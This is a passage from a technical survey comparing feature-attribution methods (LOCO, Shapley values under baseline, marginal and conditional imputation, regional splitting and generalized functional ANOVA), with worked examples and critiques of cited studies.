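When the features are independent, both scores are correct. When they are identical, LOCO gives zero to the only feature in the formula, and the Shapley value gives it a tenth of its squared weight. In the last row, a feature outside the formula gets a large Shapley value. Verdinelli and Wasserman print γ²d² for this case, where γ is the shared weight and d the number of features, but splitting the outcome's explained variance equally gives γ²(d − 1)²/d, the 8.1 in the table.

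They accept that these scores are technically correct, since dropping feature 1 does not reduce performance if another column holds the same values. But they worry that a reader will take a score of zero to mean that the outcome does not depend on the feature. They also question whether importance should be additive when features interact, and why a score should depend on how a feature performs in small, poor models that nobody would use.

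Verdinelli and Wasserman also consider decorrelated LOCO, the value LOCO would take if the feature kept its own distribution but were independent of the others. It removes the feature by marginal imputation, and for a linear model it recovers the feature's squared weight. But it also brings back extrapolation, and they call the correction for correlation a "Faustian bargain". In one simulation, the outcome is 5W plus noise and another feature is 3W² plus noise, so most combinations of W and that feature never occur. Decorrelated LOCO comes out much too low because it depends on predictions for those combinations.

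They recommend dividing ordinary LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. For F = 2x1 with a correlation of 0.9, this gives 0.76/0.19 = 4, the square of the weight. The ratio recovers squared weights only in linear models. It is undefined when features are identical, which they regard as correct because no data can separate such features. For strongly correlated features, they also suggest scoring a group, starting with one feature and adding the features most correlated with it one at a time.

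Part of this disagreement comes from using one score for two purposes. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) separates attribution, which measures how much a feature contributes, from selection, which asks whether we can drop it. In its example with three features, the second and third each equal the previous feature plus noise, and the outcome equals the third feature plus noise. The third feature makes the first two redundant, yet their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for the third.

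Zheng and Raskutti take the minimum over orders instead of the average, which gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, so only the third feature is kept. Their method requires that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. A pure interaction violates this condition. If the outcome is x1x2 and the features are independent with mean zero, neither feature explains anything alone, so both get a minimum of zero even though both are needed to predict the outcome.

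### California housing

Fumagalli and colleagues apply variance and loss scores to a dataset of Californian house prices, with features such as median income, population, latitude and longitude. They train an XGBoost model, which explains 83% of the variance in prices on average over five test splits, and a neural network, which explains 75%. They fill in absent features with values from the marginal distribution.

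The scores for the XGBoost model are variance scores. Latitude and longitude have large pure scores and a negative interaction. Median income has a pure score near zero but a large full score, mainly because of higher-order interactions with latitude and longitude. An analyst who looked only at pure scores would conclude that income hardly affects this model's predictions.

Fumagalli and colleagues interpret the negative interaction between latitude and longitude as redundancy, but with marginal imputation the sign does not establish this. Take F = x1 + x2 with standard normal features. Each marginal restricted prediction has a variance of 1. If the correlation is −0.9, the output has a variance of 0.2, so the interaction term is 0.2 − 1 − 1 = −1.8. If the correlation is 0.9, the output has a variance of 3.8 and the term is +1.8. The features are equally redundant in both cases, and the sign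 shows whether their contributions offset or reinforce each other in the data. In California, places further north tend to lie further west, so the contributions of latitude and longitude could well offset each other.

For the neural network, the loss score is used, based on 500 random test cases. The pure scores of latitude and longitude are negative, meaning the model predicts worse with only one coordinate than with no features. Their interaction is strongly positive because the two coordinates together give the exact location.

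Marginal imputation causes the negative scores. To evaluate the model with only latitude present, the analyst combines each house's latitude with longitudes from all over the state. The latitude of Los Angeles with the longitude of San Francisco is a point in the Pacific Ocean, where the training data contains no houses. With conditional imputation and the best possible predictor, a pure score under squared error cannot be negative, since knowing one coordinate cannot make the best guess worse. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore advise caution with pure loss scores for complex models under marginal or baseline imputation.

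The choice between pure, partial and full scores matters less when interactions are weak. In a model of bicycle rentals, the three loss scores are close for most features. The main exception is the working-day feature, whose score grows as it includes more of the feature's interaction with the hour of the day.

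## How far the three explanations differ when features are correlated

We compare the three explanations on the running example, the model F = 2x1 + x2 + x1x2, which predicts 7 at x = (2, 1). The features have a correlation of 0.8, and the baseline b = (0, 0) is also their mean.

| Imputation | f_∅ | f_1 | f_2 | f_12 | Shapley values | Full effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 and 2 | 6 and 3 |
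| Marginal | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 and 1.6 | 6 and 3 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 | −4.4 | 5.8 and 0.4 | 3.6 and −1.8 |

A practitioner who saw only the baseline row would report that the prediction is 7 units above the reference case, that feature 1 accounts for 5 of them and feature 2 for the other 2, and that the features reinforce each other. The marginal row leads to a similar report, but it compares the prediction with the average of 0.8. Feature 1 accounts for 4.6 of the 6.2 units, or 74%. Feature 2 has a main effect of only 0.2 but accounts for the other 1.6 units, mostly through its interaction with feature 1.

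In the conditional row, by contrast, feature 1 accounts for 5.8 of the 6.2 units, or 94%, and the negative interaction makes the features look redundant. Feature 2's full effect lowers the prediction by 1.8 here but raises it by 3 in the other two rows.

Both numbers are correct. If we move x2 from 1 to its mean of 0 and keep x1 = 2, the output falls from 7 to 4, which gives the 3. The −1.8 arises because x2 = 1 is lower than we would expect when x1 = 2.

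For this case, the conditional Shapley value is higher than the marginal one by 1.5 times the correlation for feature 1, and lower by the same amount for feature 2. The gap is therefore 0.15 at a correlation of 0.1 and 1.2 at 0.8. The gap varies between cases, and at x = (1, 1) conditional imputation gives feature 1 a value 0.4 lower than marginal imputation does.

Over the whole dataset, the root-mean-square gap between the two Shapley values is 0.72 for each feature. The marginal Shapley values have a root-mean-square size of 2.1 for feature 1 and 1.2 for feature 2, so the choice matters more for feature 2 relative to its size. The main effects differ more, by 1.6 for feature 1 and 2.1 for feature 2.

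### When the explanations coincide

The marginal and conditional decompositions are the same when the features are independent. If the model is also linear in each feature when the others are fixed, the baseline decomposition at the feature means equals both. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that for a linear model, the marginal decomposition equals the baseline decomposition with b at the feature means, however correlated the features are.

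The marginal and baseline decompositions can differ even when the model is additive. For example, suppose F = x2², where x2 is standard normal and equals 1 in the case we explain. With a baseline of 0, the main effect of x2 is 1 - 0 = 1. With marginal imputation, it is 1 - 1 = 0, because x2² averages 1 over the data.

The conditional and marginal explanations can differ even when features are uncorrelated, because zero correlation does not imply independence. Suppose x1 is standard normal, x2 = x1² − 1 and the model is F = x2. The features are uncorrelated, but at x1 = 2 the conditional restricted prediction F_1 is 3 and the marginal one is 0.

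Parts of the explanations can agree even when the whole decompositions do not. The full effects in the first two rows of the table are the same because a full effect makes only one feature absent. The model is linear in that feature, so averaging over it gives the same result as setting it to its mean. The marginal and conditional Shapley values always sum to F(x) minus the average prediction, so they differ only in how they divide that total among the features.

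### An experiment with four features

In their experiment with an unused feature, Fumagalli and colleagues varied the correlation between the four standard normal features, setting it to 0, 0.5 or 0.9 for every pair. They used three target functions, none of which involves feature 4:

- linear: 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3
- with interactions: 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3
- additive but curved: 2x1 + x2² + x3³

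For each function and correlation, they drew 10,000 samples, added a little noise to the target and fitted a regression with the correct terms. The fitted models explained more than 99% of the variance in new data. They then explained the prediction for the case (1, 1, 1, 1) under all three imputations, using the true conditional distribution for the conditional one, and repeated the whole procedure 30 times with different random seeds.

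This design isolates the effect of the definitions. The models are accurate even where data are scarce, so extrapolation does no harm, and nobody has to estimate the conditional distribution. The results appear as bar charts, but we can calculate the exact values for the true functions.

For the linear function, baseline and marginal imputation give 2 for each of the first three features and 0 for feature 4. This holds at every correlation and for pure effects, Shapley values and full effects.

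For conditional imputation, we need the expected value of an absent feature when s other features are present and all equal 1. With a common correlation ρ, this is

sρ / (1 + (s − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.9, the expected value of an absent feature is 0.9 with one feature present, 0.947 with two and 0.964 with three, so the second and third features change it little. If only feature 1 is present, the expected output is 2 + 2·0.9 + 2·0.9 = 5.6. If only the unused feature 4 is present, it is 3·2·0.9 = 5.4. Since the average output is 0, these are also the pure effects.

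| Correlation | Pure effect: used, unused | Shapley value: used, unused | Full effect: used, unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 and 3 | 1.68 and 0.96 | 0.5 and 0 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 and 5.4 | 1.53 and 1.41 | 0.07 and 0 |

The Shapley value of the unused feature is its average contribution over the four positions in which it can be added. At a correlation of 0.9 it adds 5.4 if it comes first, 0.19 if it comes second, 0.03 if it comes third and nothing if it comes last, for an average of 1.41. Almost all its credit comes from orders in which no other feature is present yet. The other three features share the remaining 4.59 equally.

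The model is the same in every row of this table, but a practitioner could draw opposite conclusions from the last row. All four features look very important when judged by pure effects, but none does when judged by full effects. They look moderately and almost equally important when judged by Shapley values.

With interactions in the target function, all three imputations differ. Here are the exact values at a correlation of 0.9, for features 1 to 4 in order:

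| Imputation | Pure effects | Shapley values | Full effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2.83, 2.83, 2.33, 0 | 4, 4, 3, 0 |
| Marginal | 2, 2, 2.9, 0 | 2.38, 2.38, 2.33, 0 | 4, 4, 3, 0 |
| Conditional | 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6.4 | 1.81, 1.81, 1.79, 1.68 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.11, 0 |

Correlation changes the marginal values much less than the conditional ones. It affects the marginal values because features 1 and 2 can be absent together, and their product then averages 0.9 instead of 0. This raises the pure effect of feature 3 from 2 to 2.9. The exact Shapley value of feature 3 is 2.33 at every correlation, although Fumagalli and colleagues write that it is affected too. The Shapley values of features 1 and 2 each fall from 2.83 to 2.38.

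For the curved function, the pure effects of features 1 to 4 are 2, 1, 1 and 0 with the baseline and 2, 0, 1 and 0 with marginal imputation, at any correlation. With conditional imputation and a correlation of 0.9, they are 3.24, 3.04, 2.80 and 3.04. Conditional imputation can therefore rank an unused feature above a correlated feature that the model does use, as it does here with features 4 and 3.

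### A formula for the gap

The marginal and conditional restricted predictions average the same model outputs with different weights. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues use this to write their difference as a single average over marginal draws:

conditional F_S(x) − marginal F_S(x) = E[(w(X_−S) − 1) · F(x_S, X_−S)]

Here w is a density ratio, the density of the absent values among cases that share the present values, divided by their density in the data as a whole. It is above 1 for combinations that are more common than independence would imply, and close to 0 for combinations that are much rarer.

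In the running example with x1 = 2, the ratio is about 6 at x2 = 1.6, about 0.05 at x2 = 0 and about 0.0002 at x2 = −1. Marginal imputation gives a draw of x2 = −1 the same weight as any other draw, while conditional imputation gives it almost no weight.

Because w averages 1, the gap equals the covariance between w and the model's output across the marginal draws. It is zero if the features are independent, since w is then always 1, or if the output does not depend on the absent features. Even strongly correlated features create a gap only if the output tends to be higher, or lower, for the combinations that occur more often than independence implies.

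The formula's one technical requirement is that the ratio exists. The ratio doesn't exist if two continuous features are identical, because the conditional distribution then puts all its weight on a single value. The gap still exists in that case, but this formula cannot express it.

To get from restricted predictions to attributions, we apply the usual attribution formula to the gaps. In the running example, the gap is 8.8 − 4 = 4.8 when only feature 1 is present and 3.4 − 1 = 2.4 when only feature 2 is present. It is zero when both features are present or both are absent. This gives the following differences, conditional minus marginal:

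| | Pure effect | Shapley value | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | +4.8 | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| Feature 2 | +2.4 | −1.2 | −4.8 |

With two features, the difference in Shapley values is half the difference between the two gaps, so it can be small even when both gaps are large. In the linear model 2x1 + x2 at the same case, both gaps are 1.6, so the Shapley values do not differ. Agreement between two SHAP plots is therefore weak evidence that the underlying decompositions agree.

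The formula for scores over a whole dataset has extra terms. The variance of the conditional restricted prediction equals the variance of the marginal one, plus the variance of the gap between them, plus twice the covariance between the gap and the marginal restricted prediction. Gaps that average to zero over the cases can therefore still change an importance score.

### Splitting the data into regions

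If dependence between features causes the gap, the analyst can explain the model separately in regions of the data where the features are closer to independent. The analyst then draws values for absent features only from cases in the same region.

Earlier regional methods mostly used this idea to handle interactions. In the bicycle-rental data, for example, separate partial dependence curves for working days and other days show the different hourly patterns that a single curve averages away. VINE clusters ICE curves, and CohEx clusters SHAP values. REPID instead uses a decision tree, so each region has a simple description such as "working days".

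Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that REPID makes it hard to describe several features together, because it finds different regions for each one, and that it has the same extrapolation problem as partial dependence. Their method, GADGET, finds one set of regions for several features and also works with SHAP values and accumulated local effects.

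Before GRANITE, only transformation trees aimed at dependence between features. They split the data until one chosen feature is nearly independent of the others, and have to start again for the next feature. GRANITE can reduce either source of disagreement, for all features at once. To reduce the gap between marginal and conditional explanations, it takes these steps:

1. Take a sample of rows, typically 1,000. For each feature, combine its value from every row with the remaining values from every row, and run the model on all the combinations.
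2. Average the stored outputs over all rows for marginal imputation. For conditional imputation, average only over rows with similar values of the present features.
3. Compute the pure or full effects under both imputations, and add up their differences over all features. The default measure averages these differences over the cases when the explanations are local.
4. Try up to 40 cut points per feature, and keep the split that leaves the smallest total gap in the two resulting regions.
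5. Repeat within each region until it has too few rows, the tree reaches its maximum depth or the remaining gap is very small.
6. Undo splits that reduce the gap too little to justify an additional region.

Step 1 takes about ten million model runs for ten features and 1,000 rows, but the search for regions reuses the stored outputs. In step 2, when only one feature is present, rows are similar if they fall in the same interval of that feature. When only one feature is absent, rows are similar if they fall in the same leaf of a decision tree that predicts the absent feature from the others.

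A simplified version of an example by Herbinger and colleagues shows what a split does. Let g be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let h be normally distributed with mean g and variance 1. The model is g + 2h, so its output is 5 for the case g = 1 and h = 2.

| Imputation | Pure effect of g | Full effect of g | Pure effect of h | Full effect of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, all cases | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
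| Conditional, all cases | 3 | 0.04 | 4.96 | 2 |
| Either one, cases with g = 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Splitting on g removes the disagreement completely, because only h varies within the region g = 1 and h has no other varying feature to depend on. But the split also changes the average output from 0 over all cases to 3 in this region, so the regional attributions explain only the remaining 2 units. The contribution of g is now part of the region's average, so its attribution of zero does not mean that g is unimportant.

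The same thing happens in the bicycle-rental data. Permutation importance, which uses marginal imputation, ranks the working-day feature second. Its conditional importance is zero, because the weekday and holiday features together determine whether a day is a working day. After GRANITE splits the data, both scores are zero for this feature within each region. Herbinger and colleagues point out that the feature is still important overall, since GRANITE used it to define the regions.

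The remaining gap was measured on test data for three types of model and averaged over five random seeds. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight regions.

| Comparison | Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-plot and partial dependence | Boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| | Neural network | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| | Random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |
| Conditional and permutation importance | Boosted trees | 26% | 6% | 3% |
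| | Neural network | 21% | 9% | 2% |
| | Random forest | 22% | 10% | 5% |

Before the split, the M-plots and partial dependence plots for boosted trees disagreed most at extreme values of weather features such as temperature and humidity. Splitting the data into three regions by hour and temperature brought the plots close together. An analyst can then use the simpler marginal plots within each region with less concern about unrealistic inputs.

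These percentages probably overstate how much dependence the splits remove. Features vary less within a region, so every effect shrinks, and so does the gap. Suppose the model is F = x2 and the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. If we split the data at x1 = 0, the mean squared gap between the M-plot and the partial dependence plot for feature 1 falls to 36% of its original value, but the correlation within each half is still 0.63. For the importance scores, Herbinger and colleagues report that features became nearly uncorrelated within the regions at depth 3, which is stronger evidence than the percentages that the splits remove dependence.

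The method works best when effects change abruptly, as between working days and weekends. If they change smoothly, it may need too many regions for a person to follow. In the normal example, splitting x1 into four equal groups reduces the correlation to 0.25 in the middle two groups but only to 0.55 in the outer two. Removing interactions at the same time can require even more splits. Memory use also limits the method, because it grows with the square of the number of rows in the sample.

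### Grouping correlated features

Treating correlated features as a single feature also reduces the gap. If we group both features of the running example, the group's attribution is 7 − 0.8 = 6.2 under both marginal and conditional imputation. The two methods can give different attributions only for groups that depend on each other.

*MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) tests how much such groupings matter in larger models, using sequence data. It studies Shapley values for classifiers of movement, heart recordings and sound, with inputs grouped by time window, by spatial unit (such as a body joint), or by both. It compares ten attribution methods, which differ mainly in how they fill in the hidden groups.

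Real data come without correct attributions, so five of the eight datasets are synthetic, with known distributions. Each of these five contains simulated movements of 5 or 17 joints, and the task is to sort the movements into three classes by the average position of the first joint. Papillon and colleagues train three types of classifier on each dataset and leave out two classifiers that overfit.

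Their definitions differ slightly from the ones above. They fill in the hidden groups with an average and run the classifier once, instead of averaging its outputs over many draws. Their "marginal" explanation is therefore a baseline explanation with b set to the feature means. Their conditional explanation fills in the expected values given the visible groups. The two methods of averaging give the same result for a linear model but can give different results for a classifier.

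The known distributions allow a direct comparison of the two explanations, with little or no estimation error. The table shows 1 minus the correlation between their attributions, averaged over classifiers. A value of 0 means the attributions have the same pattern, and 1 means they are uncorrelated.

| Dependence in the dataset | By time window | By joint | By joint and window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak between joints | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
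| Weak between joints, heavy-tailed values | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Strong between joints | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| None between joints, repeating movement | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Strong between joints, repeating movement | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

The zero in the fourth row is expected in theory because the groups are independent of each other. The values of one joint at different times are strongly related, but they all belong to the same group. Grouping the same data by time window puts these related values in different groups, and little agreement remains.

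The two correlations of 0.87 are hard to interpret because they depend on small differences between nearly equal numbers. When a movement repeats, any window is largely predictable from the others, so the conditional explanation gives all windows nearly the same credit. The marginal explanation still singles out particular windows, which the conditional one hardly does.

Papillon and colleagues conclude that how features are grouped matters more than which imputation method is used. They base this on each method's error in approximating its own exact target, again measured as 1 minus the correlation. On the dataset in the last row, the error of a learned conditional method falls from 0.87 when features are grouped by time window to 0.22 when they are grouped by joint.

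The other results support this conclusion less well. On the same dataset, a method that copies hidden values from other sequences has an error between 0.14 and 0.16 for all three groupings. On the dataset in the first row, the errors with time windows range from 0.12 to 0.51 across five imputation methods that share the same Shapley estimator, while changing the grouping changes the error of any one method by at most 0.17. The grouping clearly matters most for conditional methods on repeating movements, but not in general.

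The benchmark also shows that a method can appear inaccurate because it is compared with an explanation it doesn't estimate. Filling in zeros gives the exact marginal explanation on these datasets, since every feature has mean zero. With time windows in the first dataset, its error is therefore 0.00 against the marginal explanation but 0.25 against the conditional one, which earlier benchmarks used as the target for every method. A method that estimates the conditional distribution by fitting a normal distribution has about the same error against the conditional target, 0.24.

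Real data offer no exact target to compare with, and the usual substitute scores rank the methods differently. One common score is the correlation between the summed attributions of the hidden groups and the resulting drop in the prediction. Another measures how far the prediction falls when groups are hidden in order of importance. For the heart recordings, grouped by time window, copying values from other recordings scores higher on the first (0.91, compared with 0.85 for the learned conditional method), but the conditional method scores higher on the second (0.59 compared with 0.18).

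Both scores are computed by filling in the hidden groups with the same method that produced the attributions. Each explanation is therefore tested against its own definition of a missing feature, so an analyst cannot conclude from a high score that the definition suits their question.

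## Generalized functional ANOVA: keeping interactions free of main effects under dependence

The conditional decomposition gives the additive model x1 + x2 an interaction effect that is partly predictable from one feature alone. With a correlation of 0.8, the effect is −0.8(x1 + x2). Its average among cases with a given x1 is −1.44x1, which a main effect could have expressed.

The defect comes from computing each main effect separately, so the interaction has to cancel whatever the main effects count twice. We can avoid the double counting by solving for the main effects together, as multiple regression does with its coefficients.

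### Hooker's constraint

Hooker proposed this in 2007 for effects of every order. As Ferrere and colleagues state the problem, the effects are the functions f_S, one for each subset S, that minimize

E[(F(X) − Σ f_S(X))²]

subject to

E[f_S(X) · g(X_T)] = 0 for every proper subset T of S and every function g of the features in T

Both averages run over the joint distribution of the features. One of the functions may use all the features, so the sum can always match F exactly and the minimum is zero. The constraint therefore determines how the effects divide F. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) express this constraint by requiring certain conditional means to be zero in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*. For two features, f_12 must average zero among cases with any given value of x1, and likewise for x2.

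This rule, called hierarchical orthogonality, applies only when one subset contains the other. So f_12 must be uncorrelated with f_1 and f_2, but f_1 may be correlated with f_2, and f_12 with f_3 or f_13. With three features, the rule covers 12 of the 21 pairs of nonconstant effects. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove that all pairs are orthogonal for every model only if the features are mutually independent. They also point out that hierarchical orthogonality is a choice, and that a different constraint could give a different decomposition.

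### The running example

In F = 2x1 + x2 + x1x2, the terms 2x1 and x2 each use one feature and average zero, so they already meet the constraint. Only the product needs splitting. The two features play the same role in it, so we can try

x1x2 = ρ + c(x1² − 1) + c(x2² − 1) + remainder

where ρ is the correlation. Among cases with a given x1, the product averages ρx1² and x2² averages ρ²x1² + 1 − ρ². The remainder then averages

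(x1² − 1)(ρ − c(1 + ρ²))

This is zero for every x1 if c = ρ/(1 + ρ²), and by symmetry the same c works for x2. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, gives the same formula for products of correlated normal features. With ρ = 0.8, c is 0.488 and the effects are

f_∅ = 0.8

f_1(x) = 2x1 + 0.488(x1² − 1)

f_2(x) = x2 + 0.488(x2² − 1)

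f_12(x) = x1x2 − 0.8 − 0.488(x1² − 1) − 0.488(x2² − 1)

The table compares their values at (2, 1) with those from the three imputations. Its last column gives the mean square of f_12 over the data, which is the mean squared error from keeping only the constant and the main effects.

| Decomposition | f_∅ | f_1 | f_2 | f_12 | Shapley values | Mean square of f_12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, b = (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 and 2 | 2.28 |
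| Marginal | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 and 1.6 | 4.20 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 | −4.4 | 5.8 and 0.4 | 5.97 |
| Generalized | 0.8 | 5.46 | 1 | −0.26 | 5.33 and 0.87 | 0.08 |

At x1 = 2, feature 1's conditional main effect is 8.0. This is the sum of its generalized main effect, 5.46, and the average of f_2 among cases with x1 = 2, which is 2.54. The generalized decomposition leaves this average out of feature 1's main effect.

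The error in the last row is so small because the constant and the generalized main effects form the best additive approximation to the model. The interaction they leave out is uncorrelated with every function of x1 and every function of x2, so no other main effects could reduce the error. The interaction's variance is less than 1% of the output's variance of 9.84.

The generalized interaction can be small even though the product term has the same coefficient in the formula as x2. When x1 and x2 are nearly equal, their product is close to the square of either one, which main effects can express. The variance of the generalized interaction is (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²), which falls from 1 at a correlation of 0 to 0.45 at 0.5 and 0.08 at 0.8. The whole product term still affects the prediction when someone changes x1 while holding x2 fixed.

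The variances still don't add up to the output's variance, because the two main effects have a covariance of 1.90. Chastaing and colleagues therefore add to each effect's variance its covariances with other effects, leaving out any effect whose feature set contains its own or is contained in it. Dividing each total by the output's variance gives an index of 0.65 for feature 1, 0.34 for feature 2 and 0.01 for the interaction. These indices always sum to 1, but they can be negative. In the model 2x1 + x2, with a correlation of −0.8 between the features, feature 2 has an index of −0.33.

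### Unused features get zero

For F = 2x1 at (1, 1) with a correlation of 0.9, conditional imputation gave Shapley values of 1.1 and 0.9. The function 2x1 already meets the constraint, so it is the main effect of feature 1, all other effects are zero, and the Shapley values are 2 and 0. Bénard proves a more general version for tree models. If each tree is the sum of a function of one set of features and a function of another set, every effect whose features are not all in one of the two sets is zero.

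Marginal imputation has the same property, but it requires the model's outputs at combinations of values that may never occur. Hooker's problem averages only over the actual distribution, so the model's behaviour where there are no data does not influence the effects.

The two properties conflict when features are identical, because the data cannot distinguish a model that uses only feature 1 from one that uses only feature 2. Hooker's problem then has more than one solution.

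### Effects that no imputation can produce

The constant plus the main effect of feature 1 is the decomposition's version of a restricted prediction. At x1 = 2 it equals 6.26, between the marginal value of 4 and the conditional value of 8.8, which might suggest a compromise between the two ways of drawing x2.

No such compromise exists. When x1 = −1, the terms x2 and x1x2 cancel and the model returns −2 for every value of x2. Any imputation must therefore give F_1 = −2, but the generalized effects give 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. The theorem of Gevaert and Saeys still applies, since their removal operators don't have to fill in values. With two features, f_1 is the part of the best additive approximation that depends on x1. An analyst cannot describe it as the change in the model's average output when x1 becomes known.

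### When the decomposition exists and is unique

Stone in 1994 and Hooker in 2007 assumed that the features lie in a bounded box, where their density stays between two positive constants. Normal features are unbounded, so they violate this assumption. Chastaing and colleagues require only that, for any split of the features into two groups, the joint density is at least some fixed positive fraction of the product of the two groups' densities. Correlated normal features violate this condition too. In the running example, the ratio of the joint density to that product approaches zero as x1 rises and x2 falls.

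Il Idrissi and colleagues replace the density conditions with two conditions on dependence:

- Two groups of features may share no information beyond the features they have in common, which rules out one group determining the other.
- A matrix built from the strongest partial correlations between functions of different groups must be positive definite, which rules out groups that come arbitrarily close to determining each other.

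For two jointly normal features with correlation ρ, only the strongest correlation between a function of x1 and a function of x2 matters. It equals |ρ|, so the conditions hold unless ρ is 1 or −1.

In the running example, we can show without these theorems that the decomposition exists and is unique. The calculation of c shows that it exists. Any two decompositions have the same constant, the mean output, so the differences between their other components satisfy h_1(x1) + h_2(x2) + h_12(x) = 0. Since h_12 is uncorrelated with the other two, it must be zero. Then h_1(x1) = −h_2(x2), and both must be zero, because otherwise a function of x1 would be perfectly correlated with a function of x2, which is impossible at ρ = 0.8.

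### Categorical features

The decomposition was long mostly a theoretical tool because nobody had a general formula for it. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still calls computing it a difficult and open problem. A formula now exists for features with finitely many values.

In the binary case, *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* gives one function for each subset S of the features. Its magnitude is 1/(2^|S| · p), where p is the probability of the observed values of the features in S. It is positive when an even number of those features equal 1 and negative when an odd number do. Suppose two binary features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree in 80% of cases. The function for the pair is 1/(4 · 0.4) = 0.625 when they agree and −1/(4 · 0.1) = −2.5 when they differ. Among cases with x1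 = 0 it averages 0.8 · 0.625 − 0.2 · 2.5 = 0, as the constraint requires. Dividing by the probability makes these averages zero for any distribution in which every combination of values can occur.

The last step is to find the multiples of these functions that add up to the model. For a model that returns 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, this takes four equations, one for each combination of feature values. At (1, 1), the solution has a constant of 0.4, main effects of 0.25 each and an interaction of 0.1. The conditional decomposition has main effects of 0.4 each and an interaction of −0.2. That negative interaction would suggest the features are redundant, even though the model returns 1 only if both are 1.

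*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to any number of categories. Solving the equations in full is practical up to about 10,000 combinations. Larger tables contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so Ferrere and colleagues use only some of the functions. They go through them from small subsets to large ones, keep each one that adds something new on the observed rows, and stop at a chosen number of functions.

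The share of a model's variance that main effects capture varies between datasets. It is almost 100% for a model that classifies mushrooms, 54% for handwritten digits with black-and-white pixels, 45% for positions in the game Connect Four and 36% for matches in the video game Dota 2. For poker hands it is 0.3%, which makes sense because the value of a hand depends on how its cards combine. For the digits, using 10,000 functions raises the captured share to 86% and takes 15 minutes.

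They also check the method on two datasets with independent features, where its Shapley values should equal SHAP values. Most of the mean squared differences from KernelSHAP are small, but the largest is 0.044, a root-mean-square difference of about 0.21. That is large if the outputs are class probabilities, so the check is less reassuring than they suggest.

### Continuous features

Ferrere and colleagues use the same device for continuous features. They take polynomials in the features of S, each averaging to zero over the range from −1 to 1, multiply them, and divide the product by the joint density of those features. They prove that every model has a unique and stable expansion in these functions when the density meets Stone's bounds. The terms for S add up to f_S.

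Their estimator needs only the model's outputs on a sample:

1. Rescale every feature to lie between −1 and 1.
2. Estimate the density of each feature, and of each pair if the analyst wants interactions.
3. Build the functions, treating any estimated density below a small threshold, usually 0.01, as equal to that threshold.
4. Select the useful functions and fit their coefficients to the model's outputs by least squares.

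On six datasets, the decomposition reproduces between 85% and 99% of the variance of XGBoost models and neural networks. It uses main effects and pairwise interactions, except on the census income and superconductor datasets, where main effects alone reproduce 86% to 94%. Decomposing a model's predictions for a whole dataset takes at most about 11 seconds.

They then rank the features by the average size of their main effects and compare the rankings with those from SHAP. Over five datasets, the average rank correlation is 0.91 with TreeSHAP and 0.93 with both KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. The lowest single correlation is 0.76, with TreeSHAP on bicycle rentals. There the day of the week accounts for 1.5% of the total importance measured by main effects but 9.9% measured by TreeSHAP, probably because it affects the prediction mostly through its interaction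 with the hour. SHAP values include a share of that interaction. High rank correlations are therefore better evidence that these models are close to additive than that the two methods agree on how to divide a prediction.

The estimated effects do not reproduce the model exactly, so they do not add up to the prediction. Ferrere and colleagues argue that this is an advantage, since SHAP plots look noisy partly because SHAP has to distribute the whole prediction. This is reasonable for a plot of the overall trend, but someone who wants to know why one loan was refused may need the part of the prediction that the effects leave out.

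### Tree ensembles

Bénard's method, TreeHFD, uses the structure of the trees to avoid estimating densities. For each tree, it cuts each feature's range at every value where the tree splits that feature. Together, the cuts form a grid of cells in which the tree's prediction is constant. TreeHFD then uses least squares to find effects that are also constant within cells, penalizing both violations of the constraint and differences between the sum of the effects and the tree's prediction. This only requires counting the rows in each cell. TreeHFD adds up the effects across trees to get those of the whole model, by default including only main effects and pairwise interactions.

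A simulation with six normal features and pairwise correlations of 0.5 compares TreeHFD's estimates with the exact effects. The target is sin(2πx1) + x1x2 + x3x4, so features 5 and 6 are unused. For an XGBoost model trained on 5,000 cases, every TreeHFD effect has a mean squared error of at most 0.04.

Bénard also decomposes the same model with TreeSHAP and finds its effects closer overall to the generalized effects than to the marginal or conditional ones. For the interaction of x1 and x2, TreeSHAP's error is 0.35 against the generalized effect, 0.77 against the marginal and 0.68 against the conditional. Bénard concludes that TreeSHAP has strong connections with the generalized decomposition. It is fairer to say that TreeSHAP estimates none of the three well here, because an error of 0.35 is large for an effect whose exact variance is 0.45, and TreeSHAP's total error does not shrink between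 1,000 and 10,000 cases.

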